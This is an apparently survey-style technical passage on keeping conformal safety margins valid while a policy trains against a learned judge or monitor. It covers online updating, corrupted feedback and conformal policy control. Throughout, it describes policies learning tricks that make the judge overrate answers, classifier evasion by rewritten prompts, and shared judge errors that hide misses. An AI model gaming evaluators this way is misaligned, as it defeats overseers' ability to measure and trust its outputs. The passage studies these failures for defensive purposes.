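*C-GRPO* uses the same 200 questions at every recalibration. It argues that the guarantee holds because the policy is fixed before each calibration and writes fresh solutions, which makes the calibration questions exchangeable with a new question. They are exchangeable at the start of training, but no longer strictly so at step 50, because the first thresholds came from those 200 questions and influenced how many samples each training question received. The policy at step 50 therefore depends on the calibration questions. Swapping one of them with the new question could have changed the thresholds, and therefore the policy.

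A frozen policy still depends on the data that influenced its training. *C-GRPO* proves a bound that covers several checkpoints at once by dividing the tolerated miss rate among them. The proof adds up failure probabilities, and it derives each one by assuming that the policy is independent of the calibration questions. Splitting the calibration set in two, as recommended, with one part for choosing the miss rate and the other for setting the thresholds, doesn't solve the problem either if both parts are reused at the next checkpoint.

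The effect is probably very small here, because the calibration questions can influence the policy only through the miss rate and five thresholds, which change only the number of samples. Measured coverage on separate test questions stayed close to the target, which is consistent with a small effect.

For a judge, the risk that the calibration data will influence the policy depends on how the developer uses the margin. Subtracting one fixed margin from every score doesn't let the data influence the policy through the reward in GRPO, because the algorithm compares each answer with its group's average and the margin cancels. The data can influence the policy if the developer rewards only answers whose lower bound exceeds some threshold, or changes the training whenever the margin grows.

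Using new questions for every recalibration removes the dependence and takes less extra work than it might seem. In *C-GRPO*, the policy already writes new solutions each time, so new questions would require no additional computation, only 1,200 questions with known answers instead of 200. Physicians likewise have to grade every new answer, even when the question is reused.

### When the evaluator and the policy keep adapting

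A developer may also retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers, train the policy against the new judge, and repeat. Mahrous and Di Pietro study the point at which such a process settles, which they call a *performative equilibrium*. Their examples are lending and other decisions about people, so applying their results to evaluator training is an inference. As before, D(f) is the distribution of answers and grades under a policy trained against the judge f. At equilibrium, retraining the judge on D(f) produces the same judge.

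Their results depend on a sensitivity L, defined by

distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ L · distance between f and g,

where the first distance is total variation and the second can be any measure of how much two predictors differ. If a developer gets close to equilibrium, within a distance ε, and calibrates there on fresh data, the margin's coverage at the equilibrium itself is at least 1 − α − Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, the loss is at most two percentage points.

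For L ≥ 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and informative prediction sets in every environment. The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. Both have a single input and a yes-or-no outcome, and the predictor is θ, the predicted probability of "yes".

1. In environment A, the actual probability of "yes" is always slightly higher than predicted, θ + ε, up to a maximum of 1 − ε. In environment B it is slightly lower, θ − ε, down to a minimum of ε.
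2. Retraining in A raises the prediction again and again until it reaches 1 − ε. Retraining in B lowers it until it reaches ε.
3. At equilibrium, the outcome in A is almost always "yes" and in B almost always "no". The only informative set with enough coverage is therefore {yes} in A and {no} in B.
4. At any given prediction, the two probabilities differ by at most 2ε. If ε is small enough compared with 1/n, a developer with n observations can't reliably tell which environment produced them.

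For example, suppose the developer has 1,000 observations and ε = 0.0001. At a prediction of 0.5, the expected number of "yes" outcomes is 500.1 in A and 499.9 in B. An extreme prediction doesn't help, because "yes" is nearly certain in both environments when the prediction is close to 1. Any method must therefore either risk giving the wrong set or return {yes, no}, which is always correct but uninformative.

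This result is less discouraging than it may appear, because it concerns a guarantee that holds in every environment with L ≥ 1, even the most difficult, and an equilibrium that the developer may not have reached. A developer who stops both kinds of training and calibrates on fresh rollouts still has the ordinary guarantee for the frozen pair, whatever the value of L.

### How feedback multiplies the number of labels

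When L is below 1, coverage at equilibrium is possible, but feedback magnifies small estimation errors. Suppose the probability of "yes" is a + Lθ, where θ is the predicted probability. At equilibrium the two are equal, so θ = a/(1 − L). An error of 0.01 in estimating a therefore becomes an error of 0.02 at equilibrium if L = 0.5 and 0.10 if L = 0.9.

Halving a statistical error takes about four times as much data. To cancel the magnification, the number of observations has to grow by a factor of about

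1/(1 − L)².

| L | Magnification of an error | Observations needed, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 times |

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method that always gives informative sets can do essentially better than this in the worst case. Their own method comes close if the predictor's training loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network judge's loss doesn't have that shape. Their method for more general predictors may need a factor of 1/(1 − L)³, which is 1,000 at L = 0.9.

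A simulation measured how many observations were needed to bring the miss rate within two percentage points of the target. The results roughly fitted 107/(1 − L)² + 97, or about 525 observations at L = 0.5. The simulation covered values of L only up to 0.7, so the hundredfold increase in observations at L = 0.9 comes from the theory. In a test on credit data, simulated applicants changed their features in response to the model. As this response grew stronger, the coverage of a margin calculated from historical data fell well below 90%. Retraining and then recalibrating kept coverage near the target, but with wider intervals.

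We can calculate L when KL-penalised training reaches its exact optimum and the distance between two judges is the largest difference between their scores on any answer. Suppose one judge scores answer A at 0.75 and answer B at 0.65, and a second judge reverses these scores, so the judges are 0.1 apart. With λ = 2 and a starting policy that writes both answers equally often, training against the first judge gives a policy that writes A 55% of the time, and training against the second gives one that writes A 45% of the time. The policies are also 0.1 apart, so L is 1. In general, L can reach λ/2 but not exceed it, provided an answer's grade doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

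This calculation guarantees that L stays below 1 only if the KL coefficient is above 0.5. The medical runs used 0.01, which would allow an L of up to 50 before GRPO rescales the scores. Those runs stopped well short of the optimum, so their sensitivity was probably lower, but the calculation gives little reason to expect a strongly trained policy and its judge to converge. They might instead cycle, with the judge learning to reject one trick, the policy switching to another, and the judge accepting the first again after several rounds of retraining on the second. The theory assumes that an equilibrium exists and does not cover this case.

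### Staying safe on the way to a final threshold

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, handle feedback differently by requiring an average loss to stay below a limit α at every step, including those before the system settles. In their example, a bank automatically accepts applicants with a low predicted risk and sends the others to a human reviewer. The loss counts automatically accepted applicants who later fall seriously behind on their payments.

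The method adjusts a single number, the strictness h of the automatic decision. It begins at the strictest setting, where a person reviews every application and the model can cause no loss. In each round, the bank observes n outcomes under the current strictness and then moves to the lowest h for which

observed loss at h + sampling allowance + τ · (current h − h) ≤ α.

The last term allows for how applicants react to the new threshold. It protects the bank if τ is at least as large as the actual sensitivity γ, the rate at which the distribution of losses can shift as h changes. Suppose α is 0.30, the sampling allowance is 0.03, and τ is 1.4. To lower h by 0.03, the bank needs an observed loss at the new threshold of at most 0.30 − 0.03 − (1.4 × 0.03) = 0.228. The process ends when the permitted step becomes too small.

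Like the widened margin for the car, this rule adds a multiple of the change in the system to a value computed from the data. But Li and colleagues divide the permitted probability of failure among all possible rounds in advance, so their guarantee covers the whole process with probability 1 − δ. They also don't need the sensitivity to be below 1. A higher sensitivity only forces the bank to take smaller steps, which requires more rounds and labels.

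Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling an average loss does not in general produce prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. This objection is weak when the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, because the average loss is then the miss rate. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes a loss that changes continuously with the threshold, so a developer would have to smooth the 0-or-1 loss slightly, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments.

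They tested the method on the same public credit data, with simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that got them accepted. The limit on the average loss was 0.30, and each round used 2,000 outcomes. In the simulation, γ was measured to be at most 1.38. Over many random splits of the data, the final loss stayed below the limit but close to it when τ was at or above γ. Some smaller values of τ also worked, which suggests that the theoretical requirement is cautious. A second experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses. It needed 10,000 outcomes per round because most applicants repaid, and their outcomes revealed little about large losses.

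A developer could use the same procedure to decide when a coding agent's work can be released without human review, based on the judge's score. At first, a reviewer would check everything. The developer would then lower the score threshold as evidence accumulated, retraining the agent against each new threshold. At five minutes per review, checking 2,000 outcomes would take 167 hours each round. The developer would also have to know γ, which is how quickly the loss can change when the agent adapts to a slightly lower threshold. Li and colleagues could measure γ because they had programmed how applicants would react, and they advise real users to estimate it from domain knowledge. For an agent that may suddenly find a new way past the judge, γ may have no finite value.

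## What does continuous online updating guarantee?

Online updating adjusts the margin after every graded rollout, instead of waiting for a new calibration batch. The margin widens after a miss and narrows slightly after a hit. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the standard method. Its guarantee needs no assumption about the source of the rollouts, so it holds even for a policy that works against the evaluator. But it only limits the long-run average miss rate, not the chance of a miss on the next rollout.

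### The update rule and its bound

The method keeps the target miss rate α fixed and adjusts a working miss rate αₜ. Each new rollout goes through four steps.

1. Compute the margin from the calibration errors as usual, but with αₜ in place of α.
2. State the bound for the new rollout.
3. Have physicians grade the rollout. Set errₜ = 1 if the bound failed and errₜ = 0 if it held.
4. Update the working rate:

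αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so one miss cancels nine hits. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the margin is infinite. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and the bound always fails.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T rollouts with M misses, the working rate is

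α_end = α₁ + γ(α · T − M), so M − α · T = (α₁ − α_end)/γ.

The working rate cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the infinite margin rules out a miss, so the rate rises again. Above 1, every bound fails, so it falls. Each step is shorter than γ, so α_end lies between −γ and 1 + γ, and

|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

If the working rate starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.091 after 1,000 graded rollouts, so the average miss rate can be from about 1% to 19%. After 10,000 rollouts, the average miss rate is within about one percentage point of the target. Grading that many rollouts at five minutes each takes 833 hours.

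The derivation also gives a tighter limit on excess misses. Since α_end is at least −γ, M can exceed α · T by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ = 11, so at most 111 of the first 1,000 bounds (11.1%) can fail. The rest of the range allows for margins that are wider than necessary.

The proof is arithmetic on a list of hits and misses, and it requires only that errₜ is correct. It still holds if the policy changes after every rollout, exploits the judge or even reacts to the margins. It also holds if the developer retrains the judge or replaces old calibration errors with recent ones.

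Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility, using errors from the previous 1,250 trading days. They examined twelve stocks and highlighted four on which a fixed α clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the fixed version lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. With updating, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each forecast had missed independently with probability 10%. The market did not respond to the forecast intervals, so the experiment did not test the method against an opponent.

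### What a larger step size trades away

A larger γ tightens the long-run bound and speeds up the response to a change, but makes the margin less stable. The table assumes a target of 10%, a starting rate of 0.1 and 999 calibration rollouts.

| Step size γ | Possible average miss rate over 1,000 rollouts | Working rate after one miss | Misses in a row before the margin is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
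| 0.005 | 0% to 12.1% | 0.0955 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% to 11.1% | 0.091 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 9.0% to 10.2% | 0.01 | 2 |

With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row make the next nine margins infinite, even if both happened by chance. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. Their theory suggests making γ proportional to the square root of how far the ideal working rate moves per step, so γ should double if the policy changes four times as fast. A developer rarely knows this speed in advance.

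Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate what tight control costs when nothing is changing. They study a version that updates the margin directly,

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α),

where η is the step size. With a constant η the margin moves after every rollout, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even if all rollouts are independent draws from one source.

The analysis requires the average miss rate over T rounds to stay within κT^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β means stricter control. It then adds up how far each round's coverage is from 90% when the data are independent draws. For ordinary conformal prediction, this total grows like √T. The smallest total that any method can guarantee under the constraint grows like T^max(1/2, β), so the constraint worsens the growth rate only when β exceeds 1/2. A constant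 step size enforces β = 1, the strictest case.

Over 10,000 rollouts, a correct 90% margin misses 1,000 times on average, but the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.01 never allows more than 1,011 misses, so after a run of bad luck it has to widen the margin even though the margin was right. Gui and colleagues avoid unnecessary adjustments by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the count of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range.

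Step sizes that shrink over time also reduce the fluctuation, but they work less well while the policy is being trained. If the step after t rollouts is t^(−0.6), it is only 0.004 after 10,000 rollouts. A policy update that raises the correct margin by 0.3 would then cause more than 80 misses before the margin caught up.

### What the average hides

Suppose a developer updates the policy after every 100 graded answers. If the bound fails on ten of the first twenty answers after each update and holds on the rest, the average miss rate is 10%, but the rate over those first twenty answers is 50%. Misses should cluster somewhat after an update because the method widens the margin only after a miss.

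The misses can also cluster by score. If every bound fails for the highest-scoring tenth of answers and holds for the rest, the average miss rate is again 10%, but the bounds never hold for a developer who uses only that top tenth.

The average also includes every policy produced during training, while the developer releases only the last one. The limit of 11 excess misses applies to a count that starts when the working rate is 0.1. If a long run of hits has raised the rate to 1, all of the next 100 bounds can fail without violating the guarantee.

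Even a method that ignores the data can meet a long-run coverage target. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one as a baseline, called the Trivial Predictor. For 90% coverage, it repeats a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one empty one. Its coverage is exactly 90% at the end of every cycle, but none of its intervals is informative. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out more generally that long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any particular time nor informative intervals.

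Adaptive conformal inference can end up in nearly the same cycle. Suppose the policy discovers a trick that makes the judge overrate every answer by more than the largest error in a fixed calibration set of 999 rollouts. With γ = 0.01, the first 12 bounds fail and the working rate falls from 0.1 to −0.008. The next nine margins are infinite and raise it to 0.001. The margin after that equals the largest calibration error, so the bound fails and the cycle repeats. The average miss rate approaches 10%, although every bound with a finite margin fails. Replacing old calibration errors with recent ones or updating the margin directly would help here.

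### Stronger guarantees over time and across groups

One response is to run several copies of the method with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have recently done well. After a large policy update, the copies with large steps adapt sooner and gain weight. Yang, Kim and Park (2026) review this work in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*. They report that a later method by Gibbs and Candès controls coverage in every time window of a chosen width if the error distribution is smooth enough, but slightly biases the long-run average. A method from *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) extends the control to windows of every width. These results limit how long a burst of misses after a policy update can last, though very short windows contain too few labels for a useful limit.

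Regret guarantees address uninformative intervals. They use the loss from quantile regression, which here is 0.9 times the shortfall when the margin is too small and 0.1 times the excess when it is too large. *Regret* is the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed margin, chosen with hindsight. Suppose every error is 0.5 and margins range from 0 to 1. Alternating between the widest and narrowest margins in a 9-to-1 ratio gives an average loss of 0.09 per rollout, while a fixed margin of 0.5 gives zero loss, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* notes that requiring slower growth rules out this kind of trivial method.

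But low regret doesn't imply coverage. If every error is exactly 0.2 and the margin in round t is 0.2 − 1/t, every bound fails, but the loss per round shrinks towards zero and the total loss grows only logarithmically. A developer needs both low regret and coverage, and *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies how to obtain them together.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, instead require the right coverage within groups that the developer names in advance and that may overlap. The method divides the possible margins into narrow bands and brings the miss rate towards the target for every combination of group and band. This holds even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing all the earlier ones. Alternating between infinite and empty intervals would not meet this requirement,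 because coverage would be 100% in the band with the widest margins and 0% in the band with the narrowest.

For the medical judge, one group could be all answers that score above 0.9, since the score is known before the physicians' grade. Another could be the first fifty answers after each policy update. Using these groups addresses both kinds of clustering above, but it requires many labels. For a group and band with n graded answers, the deviation from the target shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A group that contains 1% of the answers gets only ten grades out of 1,000, and those ten are split among the bands. A policy can also learn a trick that affects a kind of answer for which nobody defined a group.

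Interval width is harder to guarantee than coverage. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, describe online updating as a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks a working miss rate and the opponent picks an outcome. The payoff consists of whether the interval missed and how long it was. Blackwell's theory determines when a learner can force average payoffs into a target region against any opponent. Their strategy reaches the target coverage on any data, and its intervals become shorter if the opponent's behaviour is more restricted. It recovers the desired efficiency when the data are exchangeable. They also cite a proof that no method can guarantee anything useful about length against an unrestricted opponent. A policy in training is probably somewhere between these two cases, but a developer has no obvious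 way to find out how restricted it is.

### Fewer labels

All these methods assume that someone grades every rollout. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) allows grades to arrive at random, with a known probability pₜ in round t. When a grade arrives, the method divides the usual update by pₜ, so the average update stays the same. If physicians grade a random tenth of the answers and η is 0.01, an observed miss raises the margin by 0.09 instead of 0.009.

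The *expected* average miss rate is still guaranteed to approach the target, where the expectation is over which rounds are graded. The bound loosens as the smallest grading probability pₜ falls. Because pₜ can vary, a developer could grade high-scoring answers more often, provided that every answer has a known chance of being graded. In a test on locating devices indoors, these chances were 50%, 30% and 10% in three buildings, and the miss rate still approached the 10% target over 2,400 cases.

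Yang and colleagues study *semi-bandit feedback*, in which the learner always finds out whether the interval missed but sees the reference outcome only if it didn't. For example, a coding agent might propose a set of fixes and run the tests on each. If one passes, the developer knows which fix is right; otherwise, the developer knows only that the set missed it. The method chooses among a fixed list of thresholds and learns from a loss that combines misses with the size of the set. It works even against an opponent that adapts to its earlier choices.

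The remaining guarantee is one-sided, with the miss rate exceeding α by at most the average regret plus a correction term. Yang and colleagues show only empirically that part of this term shrinks over time. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed calibration set needs only errₜ, so it keeps its full bound under the same feedback. The newer method has the advantage of also penalising large sets.

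*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes still less. In each round, the learner either issues a prediction set or requests the label, and it gets no feedback on whether an issued set was right. This fits a safety monitor that either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. The method requests labels in random rounds. Each label shows which of the possible thresholds would have covered it, and thresholds with a better record are more likely to be chosen in later rounds.

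With M possible thresholds, T rounds and a label in an expected share T^(−1/3) of them, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

Here β, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the method favours coverage over small sets. It is unrelated to the β in the work of Gui and colleagues. A round used to obtain a label counts as a miss. With 32 thresholds, guaranteeing 90% coverage takes at least 105,000 rounds and about 2,200 labels, even at β = 1, where the method gives no weight to keeping the sets small.

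In a test by Skalse and colleagues, the method covered the right category much more often than its bound guarantees. The test used a classifier that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on versions rewritten to evade it. On 6,404 rewritten prompts, with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the sets covered the right category in 72% of rounds, compared with the guaranteed 48%, and contained three categories on average. Adaptive conformal inference produced somewhat smaller sets at similar coverage, but it saw every label, whereas the new method used labels in about 5% of rounds.

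The guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of cases is fixed in advance. Training a policy against the evaluator doesn't violate this assumption as long as the thresholds and new labels don't influence training. The assumption fails if the monitor's decisions become part of the reward, because the policy can then adapt to the thresholds.

### Wrong labels

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, examine what happens when some reports of hits and misses are false. Online updating then keeps the *reported* miss rate near 10%. If the reports conceal a share a of the real misses and turn a share b of the hits into misses, the true miss rate m satisfies

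m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b = 0.1.

If 5% of all reports are wrong at random, the true miss rate m is 5.6%. Hits are far more common than misses, so most wrong reports are hits reported as misses, which make the margin too wide. If at least 10% of hits are reported as misses, the reported miss rate can't fall below 10% even with an infinite margin, and the threshold tends to drift upwards. If half the misses are reported as hits and no hits are reported as misses, the true miss rate is 20%.

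In general, the remaining guarantee is biased by an amount that depends on the imbalance between the two kinds of false report, and more data does not necessarily remove this bias. Wang and colleagues propose two repairs. The first ignores reports whenever the interval contains every possible outcome or none, because it is then already known whether the interval contains the true outcome. This stops the drift but leaves the bias from false reports about ordinary intervals. The second issues such all-or-nothing intervals in some rounds to measure how often reports are wrong, then corrects for those errors. If reports are wrong independently and with the same probability, below one half, the error in long-run coverage approaches zero as both the measurement phase and the total number of rounds grow.

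### Why can't an evaluator supply the feedback?

If the judge's own score V replaces the physicians' grades to save them the time of reporting misses, every measured error is V − V = 0. The method then shrinks the margin to about zero, however much the judge overrates the answers.

Updating against a second judge gives a margin that covers that judge's score, but whether it also covers the physicians' grade depends on the mistakes the two judges share. If both credit an answer for a claim it never made, a miss against the physicians' grade can be recorded as covered. Each such error lowers the reported miss rate, so the errors don't cancel out. Training makes them more common if the policy learns tricks that work on both judges. If nine in ten misses go undetected, the reported miss rate can stay at 10% even when every bound fails to cover the physicians' grade.

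Wang and colleagues mention noisy automatic evaluation as a source of corrupted feedback, but their test intervals wouldn't reveal this problem. An interval that contains every possible grade also contains the second judge's score, so the report is correct however badly that judge grades the answer. The developer would find no false reports and so make no correction. Only reference outcomes on ordinary intervals can show what share of misses go unreported because of the second judge's errors. That share changes with the policy, so the physicians have to keep grading a random sample.

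### Updating a threshold during reinforcement learning

In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) apply online updating while a policy trains. The policy is a small neural network that coordinates a cheap language model and an expensive one, GPT-4o. In each round, the cheap model answers the question, and GPT-4o checks that answer and gives its own. The policy then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round, up to a maximum of four.

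The method keeps every action whose probability under the policy is at least κ, follows all of them, and returns the set of answers they lead to. Training repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy on a question and record the cost and whether the set contained the correct answer.
2. Update the policy to lower the cost, subject to a coverage constraint and a limit on how far it may move in KL divergence. Density ratios, capped at 1, correct for the difference between the policy that ran and the one that keeps every action above κ.
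3. Adjust κ with a shrinking step size, so that a miss leads to larger sets and a hit to smaller ones. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.)

A question also counts as covered if no sequence of actions would have produced the correct answer, so at 90% coverage, fewer than 90% of the sets can contain the correct answer. The table compares the method with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains the policy without κ and sets the threshold separately. The target coverage is 90%, and costs are totals for 200 test questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

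| Questions and cheap model | New method | CPO, calibrated after training | CPO, threshold updated online |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 6.6 cents, 90.2% | 7.8 cents, 90.5% | 7.5 cents, 89.7% |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.1 cents, 90.1% | 8.0 cents, 93.2% | 8.8 cents, 87.5% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 7.9 cents, 92.0% | 22.3 cents, 90.2% | 19.1 cents, 90.1% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.8 cents, 90.1% | 12.1 cents, 91.7% | 11.8 cents, 87.8% |

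The new method was cheapest in all four settings. Si and colleagues summarise the savings over CPO as 12% to 27%, but the savings in these settings range from 8% to 64%. With only 200 test questions, most of the differences in coverage could be due to chance. The new method's sets averaged 2.1 to 3.2 answers, depending on the setting.

The theory behind step 3 guarantees that coverage approaches the target for independent questions if the policy converges, which reinforcement learning doesn't ensure. Without convergence, a long-run bound still applies, but it averages over all the policies in the run. Si and colleagues therefore freeze the final policy and reset κ on 200 held-out questions, so the guarantee for the finished system comes from ordinary batch calibration. Their labels are the datasets' correct answers, so the policy has no learned evaluator to exploit.

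## Can the policy be held to the region where the margin is valid?

A developer can also keep the margin and its calibration data unchanged, and let the new policy depart from the old one only as far as those data support. Prinster and colleagues do this in *Conformal Policy Control*. Their method takes a policy π0 with an acceptable failure rate and an untested optimised policy πt, and finds a compromise between them whose failure rate stays within a stated limit.

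### Why not release the boldest policy that looks safe?

Rollouts from the old policy, weighted by their density ratios, can be used to estimate any new policy's failure rate. But choosing to release the most strongly optimised policy whose estimate is within the limit tends to favour one whose estimate is too low by chance, as with the ten saved versions discussed earlier. Reweighting makes this worse because the estimates are least reliable for the most strongly optimised policies.

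Suppose 50% of the old policy's answers are of kind A and 49% are of kind B, both sound. The remaining 1% are of kind C, which exploits the judge and always counts as a failure. Training changes the mix to 30% A, 10% B and 60% C. The developer tolerates a 10% failure rate and has 99 graded answers from the old policy. In 37% of such calibration sets, no answer is of kind C. The estimated failure rate is then zero for every policy, so the developer releases the fully trained one, which fails 60% of the time. If the developer can choose from the intermediate policies described below, the released policy fails about 27% of the time on average over calibration sets.

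### Capping the density ratio

*Conformal Policy Control* builds the intermediate policies with a cap b on the density ratio. The capped policy writes an answer z with a probability proportional to

min(πt(z), b · π0(z)).

| Cap b | A | B | C | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 24% | 2% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 67% | 22% | 11% | 11 |
| 20 | 50% | 17% | 33% | 33 |
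| 60 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 60 |

A very small cap gives the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. The largest ratio can exceed b because the capped probabilities must be scaled up to add up to 1.

The developer then searches for a cap in four steps.

1. Begin with the smallest cap.
2. Weight each calibration rollout by its density ratio under the capped policy.
3. Add one imaginary rollout with the worst possible loss and the largest weight that any rollout could have, then compute the weighted average loss.
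4. If the average is within the limit, raise the cap and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last cap that passed.

The imaginary rollout prevents the mistake in the example. Even if the 99 graded answers include no C, the search stops at a cap of 4.4, where C makes up 10% of the policy's answers. If they include one C, it stops at 2.2, where C makes up 5%. Averaged over calibration sets, the released policy fails about 6.5% of the time. With 999 graded answers, ten of them C, the search stops at 4.0 and C makes up 9%. More labels therefore let the policy use more of the permitted risk.

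The developer draws answers from the capped policy by *rejection sampling*. The new policy drafts an answer, and the sampler accepts it with probability min(1, b · π0/πt). At a cap of 4.0, the sampler accepts every A and B but only one C in fifteen, so it needs about 2.3 drafts per accepted answer. When the cap is small, drafting from the old policy takes fewer attempts. Changing the risk limit requires no retraining, but the guarantee applies only to answers that pass through the sampler. If someone runs the new policy directly, 60% of its answers are still C.

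### What the guarantee promises

If the loss lies between 0 and B and the weights are exact, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here α is the tolerated average loss, and ε measures stability as the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration rollout is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145.

The extra term is necessary because a smaller cap isn't always safer. A developer who knew the new rollout's loss could choose a cap that keeps the average within α, and the actual search never goes beyond that cap. In ordinary conformal risk control this would complete the proof, because a stricter setting can't increase the loss. Here, however, lowering the cap can raise the policy's failure rate, and the chosen cap depends on which rollouts are in the calibration set. The proof therefore bounds how much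 the cap can vary and how much the policy changes with it. A 1% change in the cap changes the probability of any answer by at most about 1%.

Rare failures make the choice of cap unstable. In the example with 99 labels, one more or one fewer C answer can double or halve the cap. With 999 labels and about ten C answers, the same difference changes the cap by about a tenth.

The theorem also requires a starting policy whose true risk is at most α, which can be any existing policy, even a crude baseline if α is loose enough. The developer must be able to compute the probability of each rollout under every policy, and each policy must be able to produce every rollout that another can. The mix of tasks and the environment's response to a given rollout must stay the same. Like coverage, the guarantee holds on average over tasks.

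After several rounds, the exact weights require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues treat all earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations, so the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

### Losses that can rise at stricter settings

Starting the search at the safest setting also helps when the policy is fixed and the developer is choosing a filter. *Generalised conformal risk control* handles losses that can rise as the filter becomes stricter, such as the share of false claims among those that pass. It starts with the strictest filter and loosens it until the average loss, calculated with one worst-case loss added, exceeds the limit.

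The new method is less cautious than the older fix, which counts each rollout's largest loss so far in the search. Suppose there are two rollouts, one with a loss of 0.2 only at the strict setting and the other with a loss of 0.2 only at the loose setting. The average loss is 0.1 at both settings, and the new method uses these averages. When the search moves from the strict setting to the loose one, the older fix counts 0.2 for both rollouts, so its average is 0.2.

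It guarantees a limit of α + Kε, where K is the maximum rate at which a loss can change with the setting and ε is the expected absolute change in the chosen setting when one case is replaced. Prinster and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is necessary, using a counterexample with three cases, two for calibration and one new. Whichever case is new, the search picks the setting at which that case has its maximum loss, 1.5α. If K is known, a developer can restore the limit of α by running the search with a stricter target.

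They tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, which GPT-4o split into separate claims. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false according to reference answers. Over 25 random splits, the method kept the average loss at or below every target tested. It also retained at least as many true claims as the older fix and a more conservative competing method, and often many more. The language model stayed the same, so this experiment doesn't test control of a changing policy.

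### Experiments with changing policies

One such test used active learning, in which a model chooses the data it will train on next. On three datasets, covering robot arm movements, airfoil noise and healthcare use, the policy favoured the records its model was most uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues used a synthetic rule, designed to conflict with this preference, to put some records off limits. The capped policy kept violations at the 20% target while its prediction error fell. In some cases, it ended with a lower error than the uncapped policy.

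In the hardest test, a language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols. The task imitates protein design, in which many sequences are infeasible. After each round, the researchers scored the model's sequences and trained it to prefer the better ones. Without a cap, infeasible sequences soon made up more than 80% of its output. With a cap, that share followed the chosen limit, and the designs still improved.

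Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. But 60% is a very loose limit, and a developer who tolerates only 5% failures shouldn't expect the same benefit.

### Using the cap to protect a margin

To protect a margin, the developer can define the loss as 1 when the reference outcome falls below V − q (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The old policy's miss rate must be below the developer's limit, or the new policy cannot move away from the old one. Suppose the margin misses 5% of the old policy's answers and the developer tolerates 10%. In the bell-curve model with training strength λ = 2, the margin would miss 26% of the uncapped policy's answers. With a large calibration set, a cap of about 0.5 lowers this to 10%. The average true grade is then about 0.85, compared with 0 before training and 2.0 without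 the cap, so the policy keeps less than half of its improvement.

In return, the old labels remain useful. The capped policy makes no answer more than about 2.8 times as probable as before, so 1,000 graded answers keep an effective sample size of at least 360, compared with about 7 without the cap.

Long answers are harder to handle because harmless changes in style also count as movement. In the earlier example of a 500-word answer with more technical terms, a cap of 3 would reject about six of every seven drafts, even if those terms don't affect the judge's errors.

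### What if the evaluator also reports the failures?

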